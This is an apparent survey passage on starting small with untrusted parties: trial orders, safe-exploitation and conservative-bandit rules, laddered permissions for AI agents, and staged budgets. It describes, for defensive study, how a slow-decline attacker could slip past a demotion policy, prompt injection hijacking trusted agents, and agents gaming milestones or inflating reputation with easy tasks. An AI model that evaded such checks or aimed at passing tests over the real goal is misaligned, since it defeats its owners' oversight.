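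It also leaves out the cost of finding each supplier. With one honest supplier in 1,000, the expected gain per supplier can't exceed $100, so if search and inspection cost $100 each time, no first stake is small enough to make the search profitable. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) includes search costs. In its model, a buyer from a rich country is unsure whether a supplier in a poorer one can fill a large order, so the buyer may begin with a trial order.

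Suppose each search costs $200 and one supplier in five turns out to be useless. A buyer that opens with $10,000 orders should expect to spend $2,750 on searches and failed orders before it finds a good supplier. If it opens with $500 trials, each of which adds $100 in shipping and delay, it should expect to spend $500. Search costs matter most after an ambiguous trial, such as a delivery that is correct but late. If a new supplier costs $20 to find, the buyer may as well try another, but if it costs $2,000, a second trial is probably better. An incapable supplier, unlike a dishonest one, doesn't choose when to fail, but it may handle a small order well and still be unable to fill a large one.

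### Experiments with people

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest experimental support for raising stakes slowly. Its 256 participants, mostly students in Beijing, played in 64 groups of four. In each of 12 rounds, every member received 20 points and chose whether to contribute the stake set for that round to a common project. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, the contributors lost their stakes. Members learned only whether all four had contributed, and they knew the current stake but not later ones.

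| Treatment | Groups | Stake in rounds 1–6 | Stake in rounds 7–12 | Groups succeeding in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 18 | 14 | 14 | 16.7% |
| Low, then a jump | 18 | 2 | 14 | 33.3% |
| Gradual rise | 18 | 2 to 12, in steps of 2 | 14 | 61.1% |

(The top stake was 12 in two of the 18 sessions. The other ten groups faced high stakes throughout but received a larger fee for showing up, which tested whether wealth explained the result. It didn't.)

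Before the jump, about 70% of groups were succeeding in both treatments that started with low stakes. The jump to 14 then halved the success rate in one of them, while the last step up barely changed it in the treatment that raised stakes gradually. With only 18 groups in each treatment, the difference in success over the last six rounds between a gradual rise and a jump is borderline significant (*p* = 0.06). The evidence that a gradual rise differs from high stakes from the start is much stronger.

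This is a test of coordination rather than fraud. A member who held back kept 20 points whatever the others did, so nobody could profit from another's trust. The risk was that someone would hold back out of fear. Raising the stakes gradually reassured people, which is useful among honest partners but gives no protection against one who waits for the stakes to rise before cheating.

A later stage of the experiment suggests a risk that people will carry trust built in one group over to strangers who haven't earned it. Ye and colleagues reshuffled everyone into new groups at the highest stake. People from the gradual treatment were more likely to contribute in the first round (86.1% against 73.9%), but their new groups succeeded no more often, and the difference disappeared after one round. An agent that has just finished a good run with one supplier should therefore start the next supplier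 at the lowest stake.

*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) comes closer to the problem of fraud. It studies interactions that have no fixed end and in which the receiver may be untrustworthy. It shows, in theory and in the laboratory, that the two sides sometimes end up with less in total when trust can be gradual than when the only choice is full trust or none.

The first 21 orders on the slow ladder above add up to about $43,000, while 21 full-size orders would have come to $210,000. If the buyer gains 10% on what it orders, climbing the ladder with an honest supplier loses it $16,700 in gains. If the supplier is a cheat that would have stolen the first payment, the ladder saves the buyer $9,900. The ladder is therefore better than starting at full size only if more than 63% of suppliers are cheats. That threshold falls to 25% if the buyer can get the rest of what it needs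 from an existing supplier at a gain of 8%. A buyer has less need of a ladder if it can split a large first order into checked stages. Ladders are more useful when a deal can't be split or when faults show up long after delivery.

*Starting Small*, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, studies a prisoners' dilemma played only twice. It assumes that some people will cooperate on principle if the other player is likely enough to do the same. Under this assumption, players cooperate more when the second stake is larger than the first, but not too much larger.

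### Risking only what has been earned

Raising the stakes at a fixed rate requires guessing how patient the cheats are. Two rules from research on games and machine learning avoid this by basing each new risk on what the agent has already gained.

The first comes from poker. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. But it takes little advantage of a weak one. To do better, the agent has to leave the equilibrium, and the opponent may have been playing badly just to lure it out. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that an agent can exploit some mistakes without giving up the guarantee. One of their methods is called Risk What You've Won in Expectation. As Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon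 Equilibrium Strategies*, set out the idea, it works like this:

1. Start with an allowance *k* of zero.
2. In each round, consider only strategies whose worst-case average result is no more than *k* below the value of the game. Play the one that does best against the current model of the opponent.
3. Observe the opponent's move and update the model.
4. Calculate the average result if the opponent had made that move but had otherwise played as damagingly as possible. Add the result to *k* and subtract the value of the game.

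The method guarantees that the agent's expected total over all rounds is at least what the equilibrium strategy would have secured. The opponent can win back what it lost through earlier mistakes, but no more. The method assumes two players with directly opposed interests, known rules and payoffs, and an exact equilibrium strategy. This version also assumes that the opponent's hidden cards become visible after each hand. The guarantee covers averages, so the agent can still lose money in an unlucky run.

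Under this rule, an opponent's mistake adds to the allowance only if it lowers the opponent's expected payoff against equilibrium play. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors is easy to beat, but the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random only breaks even against rock. The allowance therefore stays at zero, and the agent is never allowed to switch to paper.

Jeary and Turrini extended the method to agents that have only an approximate equilibrium strategy. The guarantee is weaker, since the agent does no worse than the worst case of its starting strategy. They tested it in a small poker game against an opponent that played at random for 100 hands and then played perfectly against the agent for 900. With a six-card deck, the agent lost £0.035 a hand, compared with £0.041 for the same starting strategy without exploitation, so it kept part of its early winnings after the opponent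 switched to perfect play. Both results are losses because the first player loses on average in this game.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use a fixed budget instead of an earned one. Their agent calculates the most a perfect opponent could win from a complete strategy, and plays the strategy only if that amount is within the budget. A wrong model of the opponent can reduce the agent's profit but can't push its expected loss over the limit. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waited for firm proof of a weakness. A simpler method with the same opponent model exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. The budget applies to each hand, so the permitted losses add up over a long match. The exact calculation is possible only in games small enough to search completely.

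The same idea is easier to apply in trade than in a game of opposed interests, because the buyer can gain without an honest supplier making mistakes. Suppose the buyer is willing to lose $100 in all and gains 10% on each completed order. It can prepay $100 for the first order, $110 for the second and $121 for the third. If the supplier steals a prepayment, the buyer loses only its past gains and the original $100. The stake can grow by 10% an order and reaches $10,000 on the 50th. The limit on the buyer's loss holds however patient or clever the supplier is, provided the gains are real. An agent that overvalues what it receives will record gains it never made and risk too much.

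The second rule is for choosing between a reliable option and unknown ones. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and learns what an option pays only by trying it. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add the condition that the agent's total must never fall below a set share, 1 − *α*, of what a default option would have earned. With *α* at 10%, it must always keep at least 90%. Their main algorithm takes these steps in every round:

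1. For each option, use past results to calculate a range that very probably contains its true average payoff. The default's average is already known.
2. Select the option with the highest upper end.
3. Add up the lower ends of the ranges for every choice so far, including this one.
4. If the sum is at least 1 − *α* times what the default would have earned by now, take the selected option. Otherwise take the default.

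The user chooses the probability, such as 99%, that the condition holds in every round, measured by the options' true average payoffs. Compared with exploring freely, the method gives up extra payoff roughly proportional to the number of alternatives divided by the product of *α* and the default's payoff. Halving the permitted loss roughly doubles this extra amount. Wu and colleagues prove that no method could do much better in the worst case.

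Suppose a company's regular supplier earns it $100 profit per order and *α* is 10%. Each regular order adds $10 to what the agent may risk. Trying a newcomer that might yield nothing uses up $90, so the agent can try one after nine regular orders. But the algorithm assumes no option loses money. If the newcomer could also keep a $1,000 prepayment without delivering, the agent must include that loss in the third step and wait for 109 regular orders.

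The algorithm also assumes that each option's average payoff stays the same. A supplier that behaves well until the orders are large breaks this assumption. Wu and colleagues give another version for payoffs that an adversary chooses. It explores only when actual past earnings would satisfy the condition even if the current round paid nothing. This version spends more time on the default, and the extra loss now grows with the square of 1/*α*.

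Both versions rely on a default that adds to the margin every time the agent uses it. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that it may not always do so when actions have lasting effects. For instance, a company that returns to its regular supplier after neglecting it for months may not regain its old profit straight away.

### The patient fraudster

Some sellers in Lei and colleagues' market planned to behave well on small sales and cheat on large ones. Whether that pays depends on how much a seller values future income. Suppose orders grow by 25% at each step and a supplier earns a 20% margin. The supplier steals at once if it values money from the next order at less than 64% of money from the present one. Above 80%, it never steals, because the continuing business is worth more than the theft. Suppliers in between deliver nearly all the way up and then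 steal at or near the top. If orders grow by only 5% at each step, the lower limit rises from 64% to 76%, so some of these suppliers steal at the start instead, while orders are still small.

A fraudster with no real business, which buys goods at full price and passes them on, earns nothing by delivering. Whatever the stake, its only reason to fill an order honestly is to reach a larger one it can cheat on. If it runs on software and values a gain on the next order at 99% of the same gain now, it does better by waiting whenever the stakes grow by more than about 1% per order. Stakes that rose slowly enough to make it cheat early would need some 460 orders to get from $100 to $10,000, which is longer than any buyer will wait.

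The practical response is to cap exposure permanently, however good the counterparty's record. Suppose the buyer follows the 10% rule above but stops at $1,000, which it reaches on the 26th order. If the supplier steals that payment, the buyer loses about $17 overall. If the supplier steals ten orders later, the buyer is still about $980 ahead. Once orders reach the cap, waiting no longer increases the amount a fraudster can steal, and it has to pay for more useful deliveries in the meantime.

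A ceiling on exposure needn't limit the size of an order if the buyer can pay in stages. The ceiling also limits the buyer's loss when a good record can't protect it, such as when an honest supplier sells its account or replaces the software behind it, and the new counterparty inherits the highest level of exposure the buyer allows.

### Discarded identities

Starting small limits how much a cheat can steal through one account. But after stealing the first $100, the cheat can open another account and steal another $100, from the same buyer or a different one. If accounts are free, a program could do this thousands of times.

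An entry fee can make the fraud unprofitable. Once a cheat has paid it, the fee has no effect on what the cheat does next, so it must be at least as large as the most the cheat can expect to make from one identity. A slower ladder allows a lower fee. For the cheats in the table, the minimum is $100 on the slow ladder and $538 on the doubling ladder, where waiting until the top step to cheat is worth more.

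An honest supplier on the slow ladder would earn back a $100 fee by its fourth order. One that expected only one $100 order would stay away, since it would earn only $20 from it. If the buyer keeps the fee, a dishonest buyer can collect fees and never order anything. If a platform keeps it instead, the fee discourages cheats but doesn't compensate their victims.

Identities that are expensive to replace have a similar effect. An established firm already has a company registration or a verified bank account, so using it costs nothing extra, but a cheat has to obtain a new one for each fraud. The strength of this protection depends on the price of a substitute. If a fraudster can buy an old account with a clean record for $50, an identity effectively costs $50, however much the original owner spent building it.

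A cheat can also use many accounts at once. Someone who gradually builds up fifty accounts to a $1,000 ceiling each can take $50,000 in a day, and no single account's history would look unusual beforehand. The buyer needs a second ceiling, on its total exposure to all suppliers that might belong to the same owner. It should also be wary of raising a supplier's limit because of other buyers' reviews, since an owner of fifty accounts can have them trade with each other and leave any number of good reviews.

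## Widening an agent's permissions step by step

An owner can also use laddering with its own agent, giving it few permissions at first and more as its record grows. Most of the harmful incidents Wang and colleagues collected involved no attacker, so the record mainly has to show that the agent is competent.

Suppose a company wants its agent to reorder stock, at about $1,000 an order. It could move the agent through five levels.

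| Level | What the agent does | What a person does | What mistakes can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads past orders | Places every order | Nothing |
| Draft | Writes the order it would place | Compares it with the real one | Nothing |
| Act with approval | Places an order once someone approves it | Reads every order first | Each bad order the reader misses |
| Act with spot checks | Places orders alone | Reads one in ten afterwards | Every bad order until a check finds one |
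| Act freely | Places orders alone | Looks into complaints and odd figures | Every bad order until someone notices |

If the reader checks one order in ten at random and always recognises a bad one, an average of ten bad orders, totalling $10,000, will go out before a check finds one, however rare bad orders are. About one time in twenty, 29 or more will go out.

### A separate ladder for each skill

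Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose a similar ladder but assign levels to individual skills instead of to the whole agent. In their example, a sales agent decides freely which enquiries to pursue, but when negotiating contracts it only writes drafts that nobody sends. A single level for the whole agent would be too low for sorting enquiries or too high for negotiating.

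If an agent has placed 300 orders without a mistake, its owner can be 95% confident that it gets no more than about 1% of such orders wrong, provided the reviewer would have caught any mistake and future orders resemble past ones. But those orders are very weak evidence of its skill with contracts. If the company signs ten contracts a year, an equally strong record would take 30 years. Negotiation will therefore probably stay at the approval level for good, but reviewing ten contracts a year takes little work.

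*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) divides authority further, with separate limits on areas including spending, autonomy and delegation. The company could let its agent reorder freely up to $500, require approval above that, and forbid it from passing the job to another agent.

In Larsen and Moghaddam's design, only a person can raise a level. A simple program can lower one, and the agent can't edit the record of its own level. Ordinary code outside the language model checks the level whenever the agent tries to act, so an attacker can't bypass the check by persuading the model to ignore it. But the check covers only which skill the agent uses, not the content of the action, so an agent allowed to send email freely could email the customer list to a stranger.

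### Promotion and demotion

Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how good a record must be to earn a higher level. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule. For each skill, their agent first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then submits work for approval and finally acts alone. To start drafting, it needs only a person's permission after an observation period. For later promotions, the system divides the agent's output into windows of equal size, such as 50 orders, and calculates the share that people had to correct. The agent moves up if it meets these conditions:

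1. The share is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The share is no higher than a fixed limit.
3. Enough of the outputs pass an automatic quality score, if a validated one exists.
4. A person records their approval.

Suppose the limit on corrected orders is 5%, and people correct 12, 8, 5 and 2 orders in four successive windows of 50 orders each. The share corrected has fallen from 24% to 4%, so a manager may widen the agent's permissions.

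The system lowers an agent's level without needing a manager when corrections exceed another limit or when the work looks too different from what the agent has handled before. To get the level back, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new approval. It makes sense to demote more readily than to promote, because a mistaken promotion risks whatever damage the agent can do at the new level, while a mistaken demotion only takes up some of a person's time.

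Taken literally, the first condition would hold back an agent that never needs correction, because it can't need fewer corrections now than it did three windows ago. An owner could waive the condition once the share needing correction is close to zero.

The correction rate also becomes misleading once the agent acts alone. If a reviewer reads one order in ten and a fifth of all orders are wrong, the reviewer will correct only 2% of the total. The owner should divide the number of corrections by the number of orders read, not by the total.

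Even then, a low rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They haven't tested the promotion rules, since their pilot measured only the quality of written professional advice.

### How users extend autonomy in practice

The best data on how people supervise agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them have switched from approving each step to watching the work. The default setting required approval for every action,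 so part of the change may just be users adjusting the product to their preferences.

Users react to work they dislike. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted or objected after about half of their prompts, even when they left all the coding to the agent.

Users often pay little attention to permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

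If reviewers caught only 13.6% of mistakes, an agent that got a quarter of its work wrong would have a correction rate of 3.4% and could pass a 5% limit. Planting known errors in the work would expose this by showing what share of them reviewers catch. If reviewers catch ordinary mistakes at the same rate, dividing the 3.4% correction rate by the 13.6% catch rate gives the true error rate, which is probably about 25%.

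*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns how often to ask for permission from the user's past approvals. In one test with a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, the agent stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans but still asked about sensitive files. Claude Code's users approve more than 95% of requests, so an agent built this way could easily treat inattentive approvals as evidence of trust.

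An agent's permissions also depend heavily on its owner. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while those between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%. Most of the remaining 70% could reflect measurement error or how individual developers view particular activities.

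Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, developers in the survey mentioned reliability in 66% of the usable answers, limits on the agent in 34% and ways to contain or undo mistakes in 19%. Many developers, then, want both a good record and less harm from mistakes.

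In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval requests by default with an automatic check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must ask a person for approval again, which is a simple form of demotion. The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the automatic checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond the user's request. An action can exceed its authorisation without looking dangerous, and users rarely spell out everything they permit. Adding the missing rules cut the miss rates on 132 such actions from 67–92% to 8–26%. An owner who widens an agent's permissions step by step should therefore write down what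 each step allows.

### An algorithm that reacts to sudden drops

A program could also set the level itself, using measurements of the agent's condition. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study one such method, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP). At regular intervals, it takes ratings between 0 and 1 for trust *T*, stability *S* and risk *R*, and combines them into a readiness score:

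*g* = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*

Levels run from 0 to 5, with boundaries at scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. A score of 0.55, for example, corresponds to level 3. After each new score, the policy follows these steps:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, lower the agent to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already at or below that level. Reset the count of good readings to zero.
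2. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the upper boundary of the current level, count one good reading. After three in a row, raise the agent one level and restart the count.
3. Otherwise, leave the level alone and reset the count.

An agent at level 3 needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.70 to reach level 4. No agent can earn promotion to level 5 with these settings, because that requires a score of 0.85 and perfect ratings give only 0.80.

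Shihab and colleagues ran the policy on 100 simulated histories of 100 intervals each. In every history, the agent's condition worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which moves the level in either direction only after three consecutive readings beyond a margin.

When the decline was abrupt, TRAP lowered the level in the same interval in all 100 histories, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. TRAP also started restoring authority sooner, on average 10.7 intervals into the recovery, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. But a larger share of TRAP's promotions during the recovery came while trust was still below 0.60 (55.5% compared with 48.0%).

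They then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The table shows the average number of intervals, out of the 20 before recovery, in which the agent held more authority than its score justified.

| Length of decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
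| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When the decline was gradual, TRAP did about as badly as leaving the level fixed. No single drop was larger than 0.10 except in four of the five-interval histories, so the policy never lowered the level in the others. TRAP's result looks better for the slowest decline only because the score took longer to fall below what the level required.

An attacker who can degrade the agent's behaviour gradually could exploit the fact that the agent loses permissions only after a sharp drop in its score. For example, four drops of 0.09 take the score from 0.55 to 0.19, which corresponds to level 0, but the agent keeps its level 3 permissions. Unlike the patient fraudster, who has to fill orders honestly while waiting for larger ones, this attacker only has to keep each drop small.

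Measuring more often makes a gradual decline easier to miss. If the score falls steadily by 0.3 over a day, daily readings trigger a demotion, but each hourly reading shows a drop of only about 0.01 and triggers nothing.

Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger that fires whenever the score is too low, even if it fell slowly, but they haven't tested it. The symmetric rule already works this way and still left authority too high for about half of the 20 intervals. A better version would have to act on fewer readings or use a smaller margin.

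The simulation included no AI agent. Its ratings came from a random number generator, and its levels carried no actual permissions. TRAP's speed in an abrupt decline may therefore not hold for real agents, whose ratings could be much noisier. Its failure in a gradual decline is more certain because it follows from the rule itself.

### Budgets that depend on tests

An owner can also test an agent before trusting it with money, instead of waiting for it to build a track record. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) ties budgets to three tests of whether the agent still obeys its constraints when the instructions are compressed, whether it rejects invented facts, and whether it revises its position on an ethical dilemma when challenged with conflicting considerations. The weakest result determines the agent's tier, and each tier has a budget ceiling.

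Suppose the thresholds on every test are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with ceilings of $100, $1,000 and $10,000. An agent that scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.72 gets the $1,000 ceiling because its lowest score sets the limit. The scores also shrink with age. At 1% a month, the 0.72 falls below 0.70 after three months, and the ceiling drops to $100 unless the agent passes a new test. Random audits can lower the ceiling sooner, and any change to the model cancels the certification.

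One of Baxi's three theorems about this scheme states that an agent's exposure never exceeds the ceiling for its tier. The proof assumes that someone enforces the ceiling. Exposure here means the total penalties in the agent's current contracts, but a leaked password or a deleted database could cost far more than any agreed penalty.

Another theorem states that an agent earns more by improving its robustness than by improving its capability. The theorem assumes that there is demand at every tier and that higher tiers pay better. It also assumes that capability has no commercial value, so a more capable agent would win no extra work.

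The remaining theorem, that the economy as a whole never becomes less safe as it grows, is false as stated. Baxi measures safety as the agents' average robustness, weighted by exposure. Suppose an agent with a robustness of 0.9 has $10,000 at stake, and a newcomer with a robustness of 0.5 joins with $100 at stake. The average falls from 0.900 to about 0.896. The ceiling limits this decline but doesn't prevent it.

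The scheme applies only to tasks whose results a program can verify, and Baxi does not report any trials of it. It is unknown whether scores on these tests predict how an agent will handle money.

### When a good record no longer applies

An agent's record is a poor guide to its future performance if the work changes. In a small example from Weber and Taneja's pilot, when requests moved to new topics, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear, realistic next step was just 0.770. A rule based only on the average could easily miss the problem. An agent may also have earned its record on easy work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

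The agent itself can also change. A company may replace the underlying model overnight while the agent's name, account and permissions stay the same, and some agents rewrite their own instructions and memory as they work. In Shajari's approach, an agent doesn't automatically keep its authority after a change that could affect the evidence for it. Returning the agent to the lowest permission level after every update would be expensive, so *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring coding agents, proposes replaying earlier tasks and demoting the agent if the results get worse. The owner can then check the new version without risk, but only on the kinds of task it has stored.

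Demotion also has to apply to actions already under way. In Shajari's example, a trading agent queues an order, and new evidence then leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit. A program that treats the queued order as approved would still carry it out. Shajari's system stamps each approval with a version number and rejects the order if the agent's authority has changed since. This worked in tests with a simulated broker.

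Prompt injection is harder to deal with because it can take over an agent with a perfect record, giving the attacker every permission the agent has earned. Success rates vary widely between products. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, with 72 attack scenarios each run ten times, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automatic check switched on, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent check in OpenAI's Codex. A low rate doesn't rule out a new kind of attack succeeding later, and an agent may have gone a long time without being compromised only because nobody has tried.

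Tomašev and colleagues limit the permissions an agent can gain through reputation. Agents with little reputation face caps on transactions and mandatory oversight, while those with more can work with less intervention. But agents get standing permissions only for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, even an agent with a good reputation gets access only for the task at hand, and sometimes also needs a person's approval. Releasing a credential on a condition is a form of escrow. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents entered restricted health portals using a sign-in saved from an earlier task. If access had been limited to the task, that sign-in would have expired when the earlier task ended.

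An agent that passes part of a task to a second agent can give it only the permissions that part needs, such as read-only access to certain rows of a database. An attacker who hijacks the second agent then gains very little.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose circuit breakers, which cancel credentials along the whole chain of agents if a reputation score drops suddenly or monitoring detects suspicious behaviour. They report no experiments with any of these rules. A breaker triggered by a sudden drop in reputation has the same gap as TRAP, and a hijacked agent may do its damage in one action, before any score has changed.

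## Releasing budgets in tranches against verified progress

Besides widening an agent's permissions, an owner can release its budget in tranches, providing each further tranche only after someone other than the agent verifies that it has reached a milestone. A buyer can pay a supplier the same way. In the $10,000 purchase, every delivery was a milestone and every payment bought the same kind of goods. In a larger project the milestones differ, and missing one may show that the project is hopeless even if the recipient of the money is honest.

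### The right to stop

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, routinely pay in tranches so that they can stop if a company does poorly. Suppose a company considers spending $10,000 on software that has a 40% chance of working and would then be worth $20,000. If it pays everything at the start, it loses $2,000 on average. If a $2,000 prototype would reveal whether the software can work, the company can pay for that first and spend the other $8,000 only if the prototype succeeds. It then gains $2,800 on average, because it saves $8,000 in the 60% of cases where the prototype fails. The right to stop is therefore worth $4,800.

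This right is especially valuable with start-ups. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that most fail completely, a few succeed enormously, and investors can't tell which is which without making a series of investments. The founder is the wrong person to decide when to stop because, as Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005) note in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, founders are usually happy to keep spending other people's money while there is any chance of success. Software can behave similarly, like the buyers that haggled until a round limit stopped them.

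Staging also protects investors against a founder who could succeed but wants better terms. *Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999) analyses a founder who can't credibly promise not to renegotiate the investor's share once the money is spent. Suppose a programmer takes the full $10,000 and then threatens to quit unless the investor accepts a smaller share. If the project still consists only of the programmer's skill, the investor has to give in, and an investor who foresees this won't pay at all. A first tranche of $2,000 buys a module that another programmer could finish. This weakens the threat to quit, and the module serves as collateral for the next tranche.

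*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) tested ideas about staged funding on a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked more often on companies in industries with heavier research spending and fewer tangible assets, where there is less to sell if the company fails. By the same reasoning, an agent writing a market analysis should get smaller tranches than one buying machine parts, because an unfinished analysis has little resale value.

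The evidence is mixed. In a sample of German start-ups, Witt found that staging depended on transaction costs and on shifting outside business risks to the founders, but no evidence that investors stage payments to control founders' behaviour.

### What tranches cost

A recipient that needs to pass a milestone may work on the milestone instead of the goal. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) calls this window dressing and notes that it is most likely when the evidence is soft, which is also when staging is most useful. A founder can polish a demonstration, and a coding agent can write a program that handles only the cases in the test.

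In the software example, suppose one doomed prototype in ten passes the review. The company then wastes $8,000 on each one that passes, and its expected gain falls by $480, to $2,320. If more than 58% of doomed prototypes pass, the project is no longer worth starting. A stricter review can cost just as much, because rejecting one working prototype in ten also loses $480 on average.

Strict reviews are hardest on projects that start slowly. *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (Tian and Wang, 2014) measured how willing venture capitalists were to keep funding underperforming companies. Companies with more tolerant investors were more innovative, especially where the risk of failure was high. But every company in the sample had gone public, so the study can't show how much tolerant investors lost on companies that never recovered.

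*Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) argues that investors who tolerate early failure choose less radical projects, because a project that will probably fail is worth funding only if the investor can drop it quickly. An owner who wants an agent to try unlikely ideas should therefore keep the first tranches small and be ready to stop funding early.

A good project may also fail because the payer runs out of money before the next tranche is due. A larger first tranche protects against this, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that it makes the right to stop less valuable. If the company in the example had to pay $6,000 before seeing the prototype, its expected gain would fall from $2,800 to $400.

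Tranches also give bargaining power to whoever controls the next one. Once the supplier has built the prototype, the company could offer $6,000 for the rest of the work instead of the agreed $8,000. If nobody else wants the prototype, the supplier may have to accept. A supplier that expects this will put less effort into the prototype or charge more for it.

Fluck and colleagues simulated this problem with two rounds of investment. When the first investor could dictate the terms of the second round, founders put in less effort. Over a wide range of assumptions, both sides did better if the investor paid everything at the start, even though this meant continuing some hopeless projects. But when new investors joined the second round on competitive terms, staging was always better than paying everything at the start.

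Another remedy is to agree on the terms in advance. Bienz and Hirsch distinguish round financing, in which the two sides negotiate each tranche when the money is needed, from milestone financing, in which the first contract states what the company must achieve and obliges the investor to pay if it does. A milestone might be a working prototype or a number of patents. They examined the contracts for 464 investment rounds in 290 German companies. The parties relied more on milestones when they expected the founder to be in a weak bargaining position later, but only to the extent that they could predict how the work would develop.

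### Tranches of compute

Customer service is fairly predictable, so an owner can often write the milestones before an agent starts. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) do this for computation, using a system that defends against resource-exhaustion attacks. They measure computation in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for.

Two trusted programs control the agent from outside the language model. The Host manages the task, and the Gateway, which is part of the Host, handles every call to the model or a tool. They work as follows:

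1. Before the task starts, the Host loads a fixed graph of subtasks. For a refund, these might be finding the order, checking that it qualifies and issuing the money. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add subtasks or change the links between them.
2. A subtask opens when the ones it depends on have completion certificates. The Host then gives it a token budget, once.
3. Before each model call, the Gateway reserves the most tokens the call could use. If the budget can't cover that amount, the call doesn't go out.
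4. After the call, the Gateway charges the tokens actually used, returns the rest to the subtask's budget and checks the result before releasing it.
5. When the agent finishes a subtask, the Host tests whether the work is complete. If it is, the Host issues a certificate and returns the unused tokens to a general pool.
6. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the Host freezes it and may continue it with tokens from a separate recovery pool.

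A certificate depends on the business's own records, so the Host checks the payment database even if the agent reports that it has issued a refund or a tool returns "completed". The test uses no tokens because it needs no model call, so the stage-count formula would allow many small stages. The agent never sees the test, which makes it harder for the agent to aim at the milestone instead of the goal. But a certificate records only that the subtask was complete at the time of the test. A later step can undo the work, so an agent can collect certificates and still fail the whole task.

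After each subtask, the Host also replaces the conversation with a short list of facts and remaining duties. Otherwise, text an attacker planted in the first subtask would stay in the conversation, and the owner would pay for the model to reread it on every later call.

The budgets come from earlier runs without an attacker. Chen, Lyu and colleagues calculate how much credit each subtask needed, take a high value from that range, adjust it upwards for unusually demanding tasks and call the result *F*. If *q* is the reservation for the first call, the subtask's budget is

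*B* = 1.02 × max(*F*, *q*)

A subtask can need much more credit than the number of tokens it uses. Suppose the model may write up to 16,000 tokens per call. The first call has 4,000 tokens of input, so the Gateway reserves 20,000, but the model writes only 1,000 and the call uses 5,000. The second call has 5,000 tokens of input, so the Gateway reserves 21,000, and the call uses 6,000. The subtask has used 11,000 tokens, but it needed 26,000 in credit, because the Gateway reserved 21,000 for the second call on top of the 5,000 already used.

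With the published settings, the method Chen, Lyu and colleagues use to set *F* needs at least 19 training tasks, but one of the five test areas had only three. The method also produces no budget if the agent fails more than about one training task in twenty, and in the tests the agents failed about half of the banking tasks. It is unclear how they set budgets in those areas.

### Why a retry brings no new budget

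The Gateway keeps a ledger in which every token is in exactly one place. If *H* is the limit for the whole task, then at every moment

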